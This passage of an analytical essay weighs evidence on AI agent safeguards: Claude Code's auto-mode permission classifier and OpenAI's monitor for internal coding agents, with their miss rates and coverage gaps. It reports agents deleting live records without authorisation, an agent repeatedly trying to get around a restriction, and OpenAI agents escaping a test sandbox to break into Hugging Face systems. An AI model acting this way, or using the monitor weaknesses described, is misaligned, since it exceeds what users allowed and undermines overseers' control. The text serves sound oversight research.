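People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

A second check by the same people would therefore add almost nothing. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, and they would have had to read every safe request to find those six.

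The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits the experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

Developers might do better on their own projects, because the testers were paid to work in an artificial environment where a deleted database wouldn't have harmed them. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the same few appeared many times, the 116 misses may come from only a handful of commands, and the overlap would be much less certain than it appears from the numbers.

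The study also doesn't show how well people judge commands that a classifier has flagged. Each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Someone who saw only blocked commands would see dangerous ones much more often and would probably look more closely. The study supports replacing routine approval with a classifier, but it is weak evidence against asking people about the commands it blocks.

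By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests, but this doesn't prove that they are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely.

#### Sessions that a safety system had already flagged

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session had caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

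The comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, so auto mode's much lower percentage may not mean that it prevented harm. Each percentage depends on how many harmless sessions the system flagged as well as on how much harm occurred. For example, there might be 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, with serious harm in 63 of the flagged sessions of each kind. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode prevented no harm.

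Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer, but a random sample of all sessions would be much better evidence.

### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

The classifier did far worse in an independent test in April 2026. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. They deliberately made the instructions ambiguous about what Claude could change, and placed the permitted targets next to similar ones it had to leave alone. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel "the stale jobs" when some of those jobs belonged to a colleague.

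Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something. Another AI model compared each action with a fixed list of what the user had authorised.

| | Actions | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 160 | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Skipped the classifier | 93 | 51 | 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All | 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

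Part of the difference between 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the classifier doesn't check. More than a third of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier. Even if the classifier had missed only 17% of the unsafe actions it checked, about 66 of the 142 (47%) would still have gone through. Anthropic's 17% covers only the actions the classifier checks, so a user who wants to know how often auto mode fails needs the figure for all actions.

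The remaining difference comes from the kind of case tested. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents in ordinary work that somebody had noticed. Ji and colleagues built theirs around whether the user's permission covers a particular action, the question Anthropic had found hardest for the classifier. They stress that their rates and Anthropic's are not directly comparable.

Leaving out the actions that skip the check, the classifier's miss rate varies enormously with what it has to judge:

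| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (tester study, August) | 11% |
| Real cases that somebody noticed (March) | 17% |
| Unsafe actions under ambiguous instructions (April) | 70% |

Anthropic changed the classifier between these tests, so the rows differ in more than the type of case. Still, the classifier has no single recall figure. If a fifth of the dangerous actions in ordinary use resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled the 52 noticed cases, it would miss about 28% overall.

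Ji and colleagues also found that the permission check was stricter on requests involving shared or live systems, where more was at stake. It missed 75% of unsafe actions there instead of 88%, but it blocked 35% of safe actions instead of 9%. Lowering the threshold without improving the discriminator has roughly the same effect.

Auto mode made little difference in this test. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% without it. That is a difference of four tasks out of 128, which could easily be chance, since Ji and colleagues ran each task only once.

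The 81.0% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary work, because more than half of the actions in the test were unsafe, the systems were simulated, and there were only four types of task. One type, deleting old files, produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the overall miss rate would have been 64%. The AI's labels seem reliable enough, since a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44, and changing the other six would have moved the overall rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

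### Changes to auto mode since the tests

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It made some of these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic never had access to. On these, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks of a similar kind. It doesn't show how well the revised classifier handles vague instructions, and the August article gives no new miss rate for real cases of Claude going too far.

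Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach the agent through material it reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09% without auto mode, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent.

The same test gives more evidence about the value of such a check for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time when a similar automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current success rate may differ.

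Auto mode now covers many more people than it did in March. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscriptions in August. The current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes it as the standard starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. According to the documentation, the classifier still reviews some actions, while others skip it.

The fourth premise, that a filter keeps working as conditions change, has been only partly tested. The 0.4% false-alarm rate came from Anthropic's own employees, whose work may differ from that of most customers, and Claude Code now runs newer models than the one in the stress test. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes important changes to live systems.

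### OpenAI's monitor for internal agents

OpenAI's coding agents can access some of its internal systems, including the code and documentation of the safeguards meant to control them. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the monitor that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each session within 30 minutes of its end, looking for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intentions or company rules. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and people reviewed the ones that seemed serious.

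Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this monitor reads everything, including the agent's private reasoning and the results of its actions. Reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. But a monitor that reads the agent's arguments might also be persuaded by them, which is the risk Anthropic wanted to avoid. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary, since a model's actions may reveal intentions that it hides in its reasoning.

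Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions led to moderate alerts, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system.

That is only about seven moderate alerts a day, so the size of the review team doesn't seem to limit how many alerts people can review. As with Claude Code, an alert doesn't have to outrank others to get attention. It's unclear how many sessions with real problems fall below the threshold.

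#### What a review can still change

The monitor reads sessions after they end, so a reviewer can't stop the action that caused the alert, but staff can limit the damage and try to prevent a repeat. In one case, an agent repeatedly tried to get around a restriction, and OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewording the instructions made such incidents less common but did not eliminate them.

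This kind of correction can be worth more than fixing a single output because it affects every later session, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. OpenAI says that faster reviews would make the monitor more useful for security, and that the monitor may eventually check actions before they happen.

There is less evidence on whether the reviewers are right. An investigator who clears a harmful session leaves the same record as one who clears a false alarm, so alert counts don't show how often reviewers clear harmful sessions. One way to measure reviewers' accuracy would be to plant cases with known answers among the alerts.

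#### Why employee reports can't measure the misses

OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with incidents that employees had reported through other channels. The monitor had flagged all of these incidents, as well as others that people might never have noticed.

But this comparison provides little information about incidents that neither employees nor the monitor noticed. Anthropic's 52 cases have the same weakness, since both start from problems visible enough for a person to report. A small number of reports also leaves the miss rate uncertain. By the 3 ÷ n rule, if the monitor caught all of 30 reported incidents, it could still miss about 10% of incidents of the kind employees report.

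OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. The monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI said the test was easier than the monitor's real task in several ways.

Random checks could help, but they would take a lot of work. Suppose there were 20 million sessions and the monitor missed 1,000 moderate cases, the same number it flagged. One session in 20,000 would then contain a missed case. To rule out a rate that high, people would need to check about 60,000 random sessions and find no missed cases. At six minutes each, that would take 6,000 hours, and a long agent session probably takes longer to read.

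#### Agents outside the monitor's coverage

OpenAI said in March that the monitor covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. Four months later, an outside review that included other kinds of agent found less complete coverage.

Rein and Kaufman carried out the review over three weeks for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and describe it in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They had access to OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex was eligible for monitoring. The estimate was roughly 75% to 94% for other internal agents that used OpenAI's programming interface and its stronger models.

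These figures describe the system as of July 21, when OpenAI was already changing it. They still show why anyone reporting a coverage figure needs to specify which agents it includes.

That same month, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the tests would reveal the models' full abilities. The report also states that the safeguards OpenAI uses in production would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but they were not switched on for these tests.

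By October 2026, OpenAI had extended the monitor into several layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an investigative agent, and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. Extra layers can reduce false alarms, as the second stage does in Claude Code, but they can also filter out real problems before a person sees them. If each of four layers passes on 95% of the real problems it receives, and each receives only what the one before it passed on, people see about 81% of the real problems.

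OpenAI now also evaluates the monitor with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. The audits could give OpenAI the estimate it lacked in March of how much the monitor misses, if they include a random sample of sessions that no layer flagged.
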